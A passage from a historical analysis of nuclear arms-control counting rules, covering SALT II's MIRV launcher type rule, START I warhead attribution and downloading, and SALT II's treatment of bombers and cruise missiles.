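| The above, plus launchers of MIRVed SLBMs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 704 |
| The above, plus heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,046 | 704 |

The figures for June 1979 come from the data the two sides agreed at signing, which FAS (1979) also published. Neither side yet had any bombers in the last category. Neither had MIRVed ballistic missiles carried by aircraft either, which would also have counted towards the 1,200 limit.

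Several of the panel's other rules survived in some form. Under Article VI, a silo under conversion for MIRVed missiles starts to count when the work first definitely shows its purpose, and a submarine's tubes start to count when it first goes to sea after conversion. A launcher then counts until its owner dismantles or destroys it, or removes it from the count by agreed procedures. This is close to the wording Schlesinger wanted in 1975. Despite the fear that all 420 Delta tubes would have to count, the Soviet Union declared only 128 launchers of MIRVed SLBMs.

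The treaty also tried to prevent new cases of identical launchers. If a state built or converted launchers after the treaty took effect, or significantly changed their main visible features, it had to make launchers for MIRVed missiles look different from launchers for other missiles. The difference had to be part of the launcher's external design, so a painted mark or a declaration was not enough. Submarines with MIRVed missiles also had to look different from those without them. The negotiators applied a similar idea to bombers.

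This duty did not extend to existing launchers or to work already under way when the leaders signed. The exemption mattered most for the Minuteman silos. The agreed data list 550 American launchers of MIRVed ICBMs, exactly the number of Minuteman IIIs, so the Soviet Union accepted that the Minuteman II silos did not count even though they looked the same from outside. The negotiators dealt very differently with two Soviet missile fields that posed a similar problem.

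### The 180 launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

Derazhnya and Pervomaysk are in Ukraine. A declassified American intelligence estimate, published by The Black Vault, a website that collects government records, counted 120 SS-11 launchers there in October 1972. The analysts thought the missiles might be meant for targets in Europe, although they could also reach the United States.

Four years later the two fields had 180 launchers, and the Soviet delegation in Geneva asked for special treatment for them. Iklé, in *SALT MIRV Verification*, reported to Kissinger in September 1976 that Moscow would count all launchers of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 as MIRVed, except those at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. All 180 were of the type that American analysts associated with the SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others held SS-11s, which had no MIRVs, but there was no hard evidence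 of the mix. The Soviet delegation said only that most of the launchers had no MIRVs.

Iklé nevertheless regarded this as a major step forward. Soviet leaders had told Kissinger privately that they might accept the test rule, but the Soviet delegation in Geneva had never agreed to the American position on launchers. The Americans had also feared that SS-11s in SS-19 silos would be a widespread problem, and they now knew it was confined to two fields.

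The exception would still have been large. The 180 launchers equalled 22 per cent of the 820 that the treaty eventually allowed for MIRVed ICBMs. If the United States had accepted the Soviet statement and counted only the launchers said to hold MIRVs, it would have counted at most 89 of the 180. Soviet crews could later have replaced the other 91 missiles with SS-19s, in silos that already looked right for them. The Soviet Union could then have had 911 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs under a ceiling of 820, and at six warheads per SS-19 the extra 91 would have carried 546 warheads.

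The two governments settled the matter in six days in September 1977, as part of a larger bargain about heavy missiles. According to the Defense Department's history, American officials feared that a couple of hundred accurate, MIRVed heavy missiles could destroy the Minuteman force in a surprise attack. The Interim Agreement had left the Soviet Union with 308 heavy-missile launchers, and it was now putting SS-18s into them. Anatoly Dobrynin (1977), in *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance*, recorded that the new Carter administration had wanted in March to cut the number to about 150.

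By September the administration was also asking for a limit of 800 on launchers of MIRVed ICBMs. On September 22, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered Vance 820 on two conditions. Washington had to drop the question of heavy missiles, and each bomber with long-range cruise missiles had to count as one MIRVed launcher.

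Gromyko met President Carter the next day. In the Soviet account, the University of Maryland's *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), Gromyko listed the test rule among the concessions Moscow had already made and said they all depended on an overall agreement. Carter replied that the rule was not a one-sided concession, because without it someone would have to check every missile for MIRVs. He also said that the United States would leave heavy missiles aside, so the Soviet Union could keep all 308, and that Washington accepted the limit of 820.

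On the evening of 27 September Gromyko returned to the White House with an answer on the two fields. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that meeting records that he first called the American concern "artificially contrived". He said that launchers for MIRVed missiles had distinctive features that American satellites could easily identify, but he did not describe them. He said the Soviet Union would nevertheless count all the launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk within the 820, and that this decision took account of Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on heavy missiles with MIRVs. He called the decision "quite painful", and before leaving he asked Carter to appreciate what it had meant for the Soviet Union.

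In return, the Soviet Union kept its 308 heavy missiles and the right to put MIRVs on all of them. But Carter had already conceded this four days earlier in exchange for the 820 limit, so he conceded nothing more for the two fields. Moscow did try for a limit of 1,250 on all MIRVed missiles instead of 1,200, but the treaty uses the lower, American figure.

The Soviet concession may not have been as painful as Gromyko claimed. If most of the 180 launchers really held missiles without MIRVs, the concession wasted at least 91 places under the ceiling, or 11 per cent of it. Yet in June 1979 the Soviet Union declared only 576 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs, 244 below the limit, so the wasted places would have mattered only if it had later wanted to fill its whole allowance. But that allowance also had to cover all 308 SS-18 launchers, which would count under the test rule. Together with the 180 launchers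 in the two fields, they took up 488 places, which left 332 for SS-17s and SS-19s everywhere else.

The American side of the bargain is harder to judge, because the officials who defended it had also negotiated it. Vance told senators in November 1977 that a limit on all MIRVed ICBMs was at least as useful as one on heavy missiles, and perhaps more so, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). He conceded that the Soviet Union would probably still be able to threaten the Minuteman force eventually. For verification, though, the outcome was clearly good for Washington, because the treaty counts every ICBM launcher in the two areas and American analysts no longer needed to know which missile stood in which silo.

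### Who bears the cost of uncertainty

A counting rule can produce false positives, which are launchers that count as MIRVed but hold a single-warhead missile, and false negatives, which are launchers that hold MIRVs but do not count. The United States could not have determined from photographs alone which of the 180 launchers held SS-19s, so judging them one by one would have produced both kinds of error. The type rule prevented false negatives at the two fields by counting every launcher there as MIRVed, including those that held single-warhead missiles.

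This choice made sense because the two errors had different consequences. A false negative would let one side exceed the limit without the other knowing, and the other side could only improve its satellites or ask for inspections that it would probably not get. With a false positive, a state would lose a place under its ceiling, but it would know exactly what was in its silos and could correct the error itself by building launchers that looked different.

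The rule therefore put the burden of proof on the state that wanted an exemption. Gromyko could say that most launchers at the two fields had no MIRVs, but saying so did not reduce the count. A visible difference in the silos, built in from the start, might have done so. The Minuteman II silos are an awkward exception, since the United States got its exemption without building any such difference. Schlesinger's remark about congressional testimony may help explain why. The American government published far more about its missile deployments than the Soviet government did, and this openness may have substituted for a visible difference. Soviet negotiators may also have decided that 450 single-warhead missiles were not worth disputing.

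Because the type rule counted a launcher as MIRVed whatever it contained, the limit gave its owner no reason to keep a single-warhead missile inside. The Soviet Union could replace every SS-11 at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk with an SS-19, adding warheads without changing its count. Iklé had noticed this possibility for the SS-18 in 1975 and saw it as a way for the counting problem to disappear. The count would then be accurate, but only because the launchers counted as MIRVed would all actually hold MIRVed missiles. The treaty's cap on MIRVed launchers limited the damage, but the rule gave neither side a reason to stay below that cap.

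The rule could also produce false negatives. In his second meeting with Gromyko, Carter raised the possibility that a state could test a new missile with one warhead, then fit it with MIRVs already proven on another missile. The new type would never be tested with MIRVs, so the rule would not apply. Gromyko scornfully asked since when the United States was a technically underdeveloped country. His reply missed the point, because even better sensors could not detect a test that had not taken place. The treaty reduced the danger by allowing each side only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. It also said that a launcher would count if it contained a MIRVed missile, but that would help only if the other side found out that the missile had MIRVs.

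Paul Warnke, who now headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, judged the proposed treaty "adequately verifiable" in a report to the Senate committee in February 1978. He relied on an argument American agencies had made in 1969, that cheating large enough to matter would be too large to hide. His report added that a chance of detection slightly below 50 per cent, which American analysts called "low confidence", would probably seem like a high risk to a Soviet planner. High ceilings also helped. Duckett had told Ford in 1975 that with so many MIRVed launchers allowed, the Soviet Union had no real motive to hide more in modified silos, but that this would change if the two sides negotiated reductions.

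The type rule was never fully tested as law. The Senate did not ratify SALT II, although Carter and later Reagan agreed to comply with it as long as the Soviet Union did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Even in full force, the rule would have determined only whether a launcher counted as MIRVed, so a Minuteman III with three warheads took one place under the ceiling, the same as an SS-18 with ten. If the Soviet Union had filled its 820 places with 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, they could have carried 6,152 warheads, while the 550 American Minuteman IIIs carried at most 1,650.

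## Agreed warhead numbers for each type of missile

SALT II set no limit on the total number of warheads, but it did limit how many each missile could carry. Otherwise, the Soviet Union could have kept adding smaller warheads to its SS-18s without exceeding the limit on launchers. The negotiators took the numbers from flight tests. START I, the first of these treaties to count warheads, later attributed a set number of warheads to each type of missile.

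### Tested maximums under SALT II

Article IV of SALT II, as printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), lists the largest number of reentry vehicles (RVs) with which each side had tested its MIRVed missiles:

| United States | RVs | Soviet Union | RVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 7 | SS-17 | 4 |
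| Poseidon C-3 (submarine) | 14 | SS-18 | 10 |
| Trident C-4 (submarine) | 7 | SS-19 | 6 |
| | | SS-N-18 (submarine) | 7 |

These numbers capped how many warheads either side could test or deploy on each type of ICBM. For submarine missiles the only cap was 14, the most that any of them had carried in a test. The Trident's number, seven, therefore only recorded past tests, and by 1982 the United States was putting eight RVs on each Trident. Each side's single new type of light ICBM could carry up to ten, but no more than it had carried by its 25th launch or its last launch before deployment, whichever came first.

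The Minuteman III had flown with seven RVs but had never been deployed with more than three. In a statement attached to the treaty, the United States said that it would not test or deploy the missile with more than three while the treaty lasted. Soviet radars could have detected a new test with four, but the Soviet Union had to rely on the American promise for missiles already in their silos.

Engineers might also have tried to keep a missile's number low by testing its bus without a full load. Suppose a bus releases six RVs, then turns, adjusts its speed and lines itself up for four more targets with nothing left to release. Observers see only six RVs, but the engineers have tested the manoeuvres for releasing ten. SALT II therefore limited these manoeuvres as well as the RVs. After 1 May 1979, no test could include more release manoeuvres than the missile's permitted number of RVs, whether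 or not the bus released anything. Manoeuvres for releasing decoys were exempt if they differed from those for releasing RVs.

The number of RVs a missile can carry also depends on their weight. If engineers halve the weight of each RV, they can fit roughly twice as many into the missile's throw-weight, which is the combined weight of its RVs, the mechanism that releases them and its decoys. SALT II therefore barred both sides from fitting existing types of MIRVed ICBM with RVs lighter than the lightest they had already tested on that type.

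A stricter rule covered existing ICBMs that had a targeting device, such as a bus, but only one RV. That RV had to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. Kissinger's panel had warned in 1975 that engineers could perfect a MIRV bus on single-warhead flights, and the rule would have made this harder.

### What happens if every missile counts at its maximum

In May 1982 President Reagan proposed a limit of 5,000 warheads on 850 ballistic missiles, with no more than 2,500 of the warheads on ICBMs. To apply a limit like this, it was not enough to know whether a missile had MIRVs. The two sides also needed a number for each missile, and the tested maximum was the obvious candidate because both had already accepted it. Lowenthal, writing for Congress that June, worked out what this would mean:

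| Missile | Missiles | Warheads on each | Total deployed | Maximum for each | Total at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 | 7 | 3,850 |
| SS-18 | 308 | 1, 8 or 10 | 2,108 | 14 | 4,312 |
| Poseidon | 320 | 9 or 10 | 2,880–3,200 | 14 | 4,480 |
| MX (planned) | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 12 | 1,200 |

The deployed total for the SS-18 comes from 58 missiles with one warhead, 225 with eight and 25 with ten. Lowenthal used a maximum of 14 warheads per missile, although SALT II gave ten, because Soviet engineers had reportedly tested the missile in a way that would let it release 14. Using ten would have given 3,080 SS-18 warheads and lowered the Soviet total by 1,232.

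The Minuteman III or SS-18 force alone would have exceeded the proposed limit of 2,500 warheads for all ICBMs. If it had no other ICBMs, the United States could have kept 357 Minuteman IIIs counted at seven warheads each, or 833 counted at their real load of three.

Counting each missile at its maximum also gives each side a reason to load every missile fully. If the United States had kept 357 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, it would have had 1,071 warheads, but 2,499 would have counted toward the limit. Loading seven on each missile would have added 1,428 warheads without changing the count.

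Lowenthal warned that such a rule would leave both sides with fewer launchers, and that a surprise attack might look more promising with fewer targets to hit. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each silo. To destroy 2,499 warheads on 357 missiles, it needs 714 of its own, so it destroys 3.5 for each one it uses. If the same number of warheads is spread over 833 missiles, the attacker needs 1,666 and destroys only 1.5 for each one it uses.

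One alternative was to accept each side's word about how many warheads its missiles actually carried, as SALT II had done with the Minuteman III. Lowenthal thought this would be very difficult under a treaty with much lower limits, because the incentive to cheat would be greater. Another alternative was to inspect the missiles, but he expected the Soviet Union to refuse and thought the United States might too.

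### The agreed numbers in START I

The two governments settled most of the warhead numbers at the Washington summit in December 1987, and START I, signed in July 1991, used them. Most of what follows comes from the American government's official commentary on the treaty, published as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. For each missile type in service, the two sides agreed on a number and wrote it into a memorandum attached to the treaty, without having to derive it from a test.

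The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives missile and warhead totals for September 1990. Dividing the warheads by the missiles gives the agreed number for each American type. For instance, 500 Minuteman IIIs counted as 1,500 warheads, or three each.

| Missile | SALT II maximum | START I number |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 7 | 3 |
| Poseidon | 14 | 10 |
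| Trident I (C-4) | 7 | 8 |
| MX | not yet tested | 10 |
| SS-18 | 10 | 10 |
| SS-N-18 | 7 | 3 |

These numbers are close to the warhead loads Lowenthal reported for the American missiles in 1982. The United States no longer had to choose between wasting places under the limit and adding warheads to the Minuteman III.

The treaty uses "warhead" as a unit of account and "reentry vehicle" for the physical object. To find a side's total, officials multiplied the number of deployed missiles of each type by its agreed number and added up the results. In September 1990 the American calculation for ballistic missiles was:

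- Minuteman II: 450 × 1 = 450
- Minuteman III: 500 × 3 = 1,500
- MX: 50 × 10 = 500
- Poseidon: 192 × 10 = 1,920
- Trident I: 384 × 8 = 3,072
- Trident II: the remaining 768

The total was 8,210 attributed warheads. Each deployed launcher counted as containing a missile even if its owner had removed the missile, so an empty MX silo still counted as ten warheads.

Article II of the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the text of START I, applied these totals to a set of limits that both sides had to reach within seven years of the treaty taking effect:

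| What counts | Limit | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 154 | 0 | 308 |
| All warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |
| Throw-weight of ballistic missiles (tonnes) | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

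Another limit allowed 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs, which neither side exceeded. The figures for all warheads include bombers, which counted for fewer weapons than they could carry. The throw-weight limit capped the total payload a side's missiles could lift, regardless of how many warheads each missile was agreed to carry. It required the Soviet Union to cut its throw-weight by 46 per cent but required no cut from the United States.

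Article V also barred each side from testing or deploying a missile with more RVs than the number agreed for its type, and from raising that number later. No missile could carry more than ten. The ban on tests also covered simulated releases, so a Minuteman III test that released three RVs and then simulated the release of a fourth would have broken the treaty. Inspectors could also check the RVs on a sample of deployed missiles.

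This made it safer for Moscow to accept a count of three warheads for a missile that had flown with seven. The United States still had the results of its old tests, but it could not repeat them. The MX posed a similar but smaller problem. It was designed to hold 12 RVs, but it did not fly with a full set of ten until its 12th test, in May 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AF Conducts Successful Test of MX Missile*. START counted it as carrying ten, which matched its tests but not its full capacity.

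Some Soviet SS-11s carried three RVs, but the two sides agreed to count each SS-11 as carrying one warhead because crews could not aim the RVs separately. This exception did not apply to future types of missile, on which every RV in a cluster would count.

### The 40 per cent rule for new types

The two sides could not agree in advance on numbers for missiles that did not yet exist. For these, START I again used flight tests. The number for a new type would be the highest number of RVs the bus released in any one test, counting each release manoeuvre it made without releasing an RV as one more.

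A state could still have kept the number artificially low by testing a large missile with only one or two RVs. The negotiators therefore added a minimum based on the missile's size, known informally as the 40 per cent rule:

minimum number = 0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest RV tested on that type, rounded down.

For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kg whose lightest tested RV weighs 100 kg, this gives:

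0.4 × 1,100 ÷ 100 = 4.4, so at least 4 warheads.

The missile would count as carrying four warheads even if it had been flight-tested with only two reentry vehicles, because four was the minimum. A higher tested number would replace the minimum, so a missile tested with six would count as carrying six.

The official analysis, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains the choice of 40 per cent. Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for RVs and the rest for fuel, guidance and the release mechanism. A 50 per cent figure would therefore have been closer to real capacity and given a minimum of five in the example. But some inefficient Soviet designs used less than half, and the Soviet Union insisted on 40 per cent so that none of its missiles would be attributed more warheads than it could carry. An efficient missile could therefore have room for one or two more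 warheads than its minimum number, though its owner could not lawfully deploy them.

The result also depends on which RVs a state chooses to test. If the lightest RV on the same missile weighed 300 kg, the calculation would give 1.47, or a minimum of one warhead. A state that then wanted to switch to more, lighter RVs could not test them on that missile under Article V if the result would raise its number. It would have had to deploy a combination it had never flown, although it might have tested the lighter RVs on a different missile. President Carter had pointed out much the same weakness in the SALT II type rule in 1977.

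Two situations needed special treatment. First, the 40 per cent rule might make little sense for a future missile whose front section was very different from existing ones. Each side could have up to two types of missile with such a design. A joint commission would decide whether the rule applied to them, and until then the maximum number of warheads tested would stand. Second, a state might finish a silo before it had flown the missile intended for it. An untested missile had no agreed warhead number, so the state had to declare that the silo held an existing type and convert the silo later.

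### Downloading

When a missile type is counted at a fixed number of warheads, removing warheads from a missile doesn't lower the count. If American crews had removed two of the three warheads from every Minuteman III, the force would still have counted as 1,500 warheads. "Downloading" was a procedure that allowed a state to remove warheads and be assigned a lower number. It appealed to the armed forces because they could meet the limits with missiles they already had. *START II* (Gaines 1991), a study for the US Department of Energy, notes that downloading kept costs down and let the services maintain their existing commands.

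START I restricted downloading in several ways:

- Each side could take credit for at most 1,250 removed warheads at any one time.
- The United States could download the Minuteman III and up to two other existing types. The Soviet Union could download up to two types besides the SS-N-18.
- Reductions on these other types could not exceed 500 warheads in total, or four on any one missile.
- Neither side could download a new type of missile, and the Soviet Union could not download the SS-18.

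If the United States had cut all 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one, it would have used 1,000 of its 1,250 credits, leaving 250 for other missiles. But START data from the mid-2000s, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, show 500 Minuteman IIIs counting as 1,200 warheads, a reduction of only 300. This would fit, for example, 150 missiles with one warhead and 350 with three.

Under START I, missiles of the same type with different agreed warhead numbers had to be kept at different bases or, for submarine missiles, at bases on different oceans. The Soviet Union kept all its submarines with SS-N-23 missiles on one ocean, so it would have had to download all of these missiles or none. The rule dealt with the problem of mixed bases such as Malmstrom, because an inspector who knew a missile's base also knew how many RVs it was allowed to carry.

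The SS-N-18 was the first missile to go through a version of this process. At the 1987 summit the two sides had counted it as carrying seven warheads, the number in its SALT II entry. In late 1990 Soviet officials told the Americans that every SS-N-18 now carried three. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter on 30 December. He wrote that the Soviet Union had destroyed its entire stock of front ends for seven RVs, no longer made them, and had designed the remaining ones so they could hold no more than three.

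The United States accepted the lower number but counted the reduction against the Soviet allowance. Each deployed SS-N-18 used four of the 1,250 credits, so 100 missiles saved the Soviet Union 400 places under the warhead limit and used 400 credits. Like the SS-N-18, the Minuteman III had been tested with seven RVs and counted as three, but this gap of four used no American credits because the 1987 agreement had set the missile's starting number at three. Only a further cut, to two or one, would use any.

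Specialists disagreed about whether downloading silo missiles (removing some of their warheads) made war less likely. Gaines thought the value of downloading might be doubtful if it kept more missiles in vulnerable silos, because stability improves as the number of vulnerable targets falls. The counterargument was that an attacker who aims two warheads at a silo holding a single-warhead missile uses more warheads than it destroys. Gaines did not find this compelling, because the owner of a vulnerable missile might still feel pressure to fire it on warning of an attack. Both arguments have merit, since downloading reduces what an attacker gains by destroying a missile but does not make the missile harder to destroy.

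### Uploading

A crew that can take warheads off a missile can usually put them back. Mozley (1990), in *Verifying the Number of Warheads on Multiple-warhead Missiles through On-site Inspections*, estimated how long this would take. For some silo missiles, a crew might be able to work on the missile in place or after lifting it slightly. It would remove the nose cone, then add warheads or replace the whole bus with one that carried more. Because this resembles routine maintenance, a well-trained crew might need little more than a day. Several crews could restore hundreds of missiles in a month or two.

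Restoring warheads to submarine and mobile missiles would take longer, because crews would probably have to remove each missile from its launcher and take it to a special facility, which might take a week or more. Restoring hundreds of missiles could take several months, and the other side would probably notice. Mozley therefore thought downloading could be a useful part of an agreement for these missiles, but at best a temporary measure for silo missiles that crews could restore quickly. In general, he preferred treaties that removed whole missiles, or launch tubes from submarines.

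START I limited warheads only through the missiles and bombers that carried them, so a state could store the warheads it removed and use them later for uploading, which means adding warheads to deployed missiles. Gaines concluded that inspectors could detect uploading but could not prevent it. The danger was breakout, in which one side rapidly expands its forces beyond the treaty limits during a crisis.

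The restrictions on downloading were meant to keep any such expansion small. If a side at the limit of 4,900 ballistic missile warheads had restored all 1,250 downloaded warheads, its total would have grown by about a quarter. Gaines judged that the restrictions would stop uploading from becoming militarily significant. This is plausible for arsenals of that size, especially since many of the other side's warheads would be on submarines at sea. An extra 1,250 warheads would matter much more if each side had only 2,000.

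Other provisions made uploading slower. RVs sit on a platform, and if a downloaded missile keeps its original platform, the empty positions are ready for use. START I required the owner to destroy the old platform and install a new one on every downloaded Minuteman III, and on any other type that lost more than two warheads. To upload these missiles, the owner would then need new platforms as well as warheads.

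This requirement was weaker than it sounds because the treaty did not define an RV platform, so each side decided what to destroy. There was also no procedure for checking the destruction, so a state could have kept a secret stock of old platforms. Most types of missile could lose one or two warheads and keep their original platform. Shevardnadze's assurance about the SS-N-18 had the same limitation, since inspectors could confirm that a missile now carried three RVs but had not watched the destruction of the parts that once held seven.

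Another provision discouraged downloading. If a side downloaded any ICBM other than the Minuteman III, it could not deploy a new type of ICBM with more attributed warheads than the lowest number attributed to a downloaded one. For example, a side that cut an existing ICBM to six warheads could not introduce a new type with more than six. A similar rule applied to submarine missiles, but downloading the SS-N-18 did not trigger it. Gaines described this as a ratchet that lowered the maximum load over time.

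For the SS-18, the negotiators took the approach Mozley preferred. Each missile had to keep its agreed number of ten warheads, and the Soviet Union had to eliminate at least 22 launchers a year until 154 remained, which would take seven years. To reverse this, it would have had to build new silos, which satellites could see. If unrestricted downloading had been allowed, the Soviet Union could have met the limit of 1,540 warheads by keeping all 308 missiles with five warheads each, and could later have restored the other 1,540.

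The downloading limits did not cover the largest gap, which was between the agreed number for a type of missile and the most warheads it had carried in a test. The 1,250 credits measured only reductions from the agreed numbers. The 500 Minuteman IIIs each had a tested maximum four higher than their agreed number, which represents another 2,000 warheads on paper. To use that capacity, the United States would have had to rely on old tests and make equipment it had never deployed. This would have been slower and less certain than returning two warheads to a missile that had carried them a few years earlier.

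New START later counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of using an agreed number for each type. According to the Arms Control Association, an agreed number would have overcounted the warheads on Trident submarines. In September 2025 Russia proposed that it and the United States keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. The United States did not respond, according to the Association's *New START at a Glance*. Since February 2026 no treaty has limited how many warheads either country can put back on its missiles.

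The United States still sometimes tests the Minuteman III with more than one reentry vehicle. A test in March 2026 carried two, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles*. Most tests carry one, but tests in 2023 and November 2024 carried three, the number START I had assigned to the missile.

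## Bombers, visible differences and discounted weapon numbers

Flight tests show how many warheads a missile can release, and a missile in its silo can keep the same load for years. Negotiators had no comparable evidence for bombers, and the Interim Agreement of 1972 did not cover them. SALT II counted each heavy bomber as one unit within the overall limit of 2,400, which was due to fall to 2,250 in 1981. When the treaty was signed, the United States declared 573 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union 156, according to the data published with the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

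### One airframe, several jobs

Satellites could find bombers easily because they are large and usually parked in the open. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* recounts that an American satellite photographed a new Soviet bomber at its factory in Kazan in August 1969, about five years before the aircraft entered service. After Ukrainian drones attacked a Russian air base near Irkutsk in June 2025, satellite images showed wrecked bombers of the same type within a day.

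An aircraft's purpose was harder to identify than a missile silo's. A factory can build the same airframe as a bomber, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight, or a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines, while a silo has no comparable second use. The different versions of an aircraft can look much alike from above, and a workshop may be able to convert one into another.

A bomber's load can also change from one day to the next. The US Air Force has displayed a B-52 at Barksdale, a bomber base in Louisiana, with two kinds of nuclear bomb and two kinds of cruise missile. In peacetime, crews normally keep these weapons in bunkers, so an observer who looked inside every bomber on an ordinary day would count no nuclear weapons.

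Cruise missiles made this worse. An air-launched cruise missile (ALCM) is a small pilotless jet that a bomber releases far from the target. Robert O'Neill's preface to Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980) explains that nobody could reliably determine such a missile's range or type of warhead from its appearance, its tests or what carried it. SALT II dealt with range through a type rule like the one for MIRVs. If a cruise missile had flown more than 600 km in a test, all missiles of that type counted as long-range. Shorter-range types had to look different from long-range ones to escape the limits.

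### How a visible difference took an aircraft out of the count

SALT II listed four existing types of heavy bomber: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tu-95 and Myasishchev, which NATO called the Bear and the Bison. It also covered future types that could do the same job at least as well, and any type of bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles. The two sides agreed to count every aircraft of a covered type.

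This would have covered tankers and other aircraft that shared a bomber's airframe, so the negotiators exempted any aircraft with a "functionally related observable difference" (FROD). The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists defines a FROD as an observable feature that indicates whether an aircraft can perform a limited mission. The other side had to be able to verify the difference by national technical means, though the owner could help by taking "cooperative measures".

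Suppose a state wants to use some of its bombers as tankers. The aircraft no longer count if it removes the bomb bays and closes the fuselage over the gap, because they cannot drop bombs and satellite photographs can show the change. If the state merely declares that the aircraft are tankers and leaves the bomb bays in place, they still count. As with the launchers at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the owner has to prove that they should not.

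The word "functionally" rules out features that only identify an aircraft. A white stripe on every tanker would be visible from space, but it would not affect the aircraft's ability to drop bombs, and its value would depend on the owner applying it honestly. A missing bomb bay is evidence that the aircraft cannot drop bombs. The owner could rebuild the bay, but this would take workshop time and the result might be visible.

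For the four existing types of heavy bomber, SALT II nevertheless required only "externally observable differences" between aircraft equipped for long-range cruise missiles and those without them. These differences did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. The same rule applied to bombers equipped for air-launched ballistic missiles. For any other type of bomber, the owner had to show with a functionally related observable difference (FROD) that an aircraft could not carry out the cruise-missile mission.

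The treaty does not explain the concession, but misclassifying a B-52 mattered less than wrongly classifying an aircraft as a tanker. A B-52 without cruise missiles still counted towards the 2,250 limit as a heavy bomber. The label determined only whether it also counted towards the 1,320 limit, which covered MIRVed missiles and cruise-missile bombers. An aircraft wrongly classified as a tanker would have escaped both limits. The concession also meant that neither air force had to rebuild bombers it wanted to keep using as bombers.

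Conversion in the other direction had to meet the stricter test. The agreed principles required functional differences before a converted bomber could leave the totals, whether it was giving up its role as a heavy bomber or only its cruise missiles. A label could therefore keep an unconverted B-52 out of the 1,320, but would not have been enough to remove one that had carried cruise missiles. The two governments left the detailed procedures to a joint commission.

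The rule also had to stop a state from turning other aircraft into bombers. The treaty defined "bombers" as aircraft of types originally built to carry bombs or missiles, which left out airliners and military transports. Article VIII therefore barred both sides from converting non-bombers to carry long-range cruise missiles or to do a heavy bomber's job, though each side could equip up to 16 aircraft for missile testing.

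### Tankers, patrol aircraft and B-52s

The Soviet Union used 31 Bisons as tankers. They were equal in number to a fifth of its declared force of 156 heavy bombers, so it mattered whether they counted. Under the FROD rule, the Soviet Union promised to give all 31 functional differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force, so the deadline never took effect.

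The two sides treated the Tu-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft closely related to the Tu-95 bomber, much more leniently. An agreed statement declared that Tu-142s "in their current configuration" belonged to a different type and exempted them from the FROD rule. The Soviet Union could keep improving them for hunting submarines. The statement also ruled out using the case as a precedent.

The exemption relied on what American analysts already knew about the aircraft, since the treaty required no new feature and did not describe the current one. If Soviet engineers had later fitted Tu-142s for bombing, the United States could have objected, but it would have had to prove that the configuration had changed, whereas under the FROD rule the Soviet Union would have had to show that the aircraft could not bomb. An exemption by name is quick to negotiate and tolerable for one aircraft that both sides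 know well, but a treaty that relied on many such exemptions would lose the advantage of a general rule.

The US Air Force labeled its cruise-missile B-52Gs with a curved fairing where the front of each wing meets the fuselage. The fairing played no part in carrying or launching missiles. Soviet analysts could use it to count the B-52s that the United States admitted were cruise-missile bombers, but the Air Force could still have hung missiles on a B-52 without one. The analysts would have had to detect that in some other way, perhaps by photographing missiles or loading equipment at a base that wasn't supposed to have them.

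The label worked as long as the United States did not want to hide its bombers, and the country eventually broke the limit openly. In November 1986 a B-52G landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas after a workshop at another base had modified it to carry cruise missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reports that it was the 131st such B-52 and took the American total past the limit of 1,320. The Pentagon announced the landing.

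Each cruise-missile bomber took one place under the 1,320 limit, however many missiles it carried. The treaty separately barred each side from equipping an existing type of bomber for more than 20 long-range ALCMs, and the average across all of a side's cruise-missile bombers could not exceed 28. Because existing types were capped at 20, the average mattered only for future aircraft. A new type could have carried 40, for instance, if the side had enough bombers with 20 to keep the average within 28. In calculating the average, each bomber counted as carrying the most missiles that any bomber of its type was equipped for, so daily changes in loading made no difference.

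A B-52 with 20 cruise missiles therefore took up one place, the same as a Minuteman III with three warheads. Ballistic missiles could fill at most 1,200 of the 1,320 places, which left 120 that only cruise-missile bombers could use. If bombers of existing types filled those places, they could carry 2,400 cruise missiles (120 × 20).

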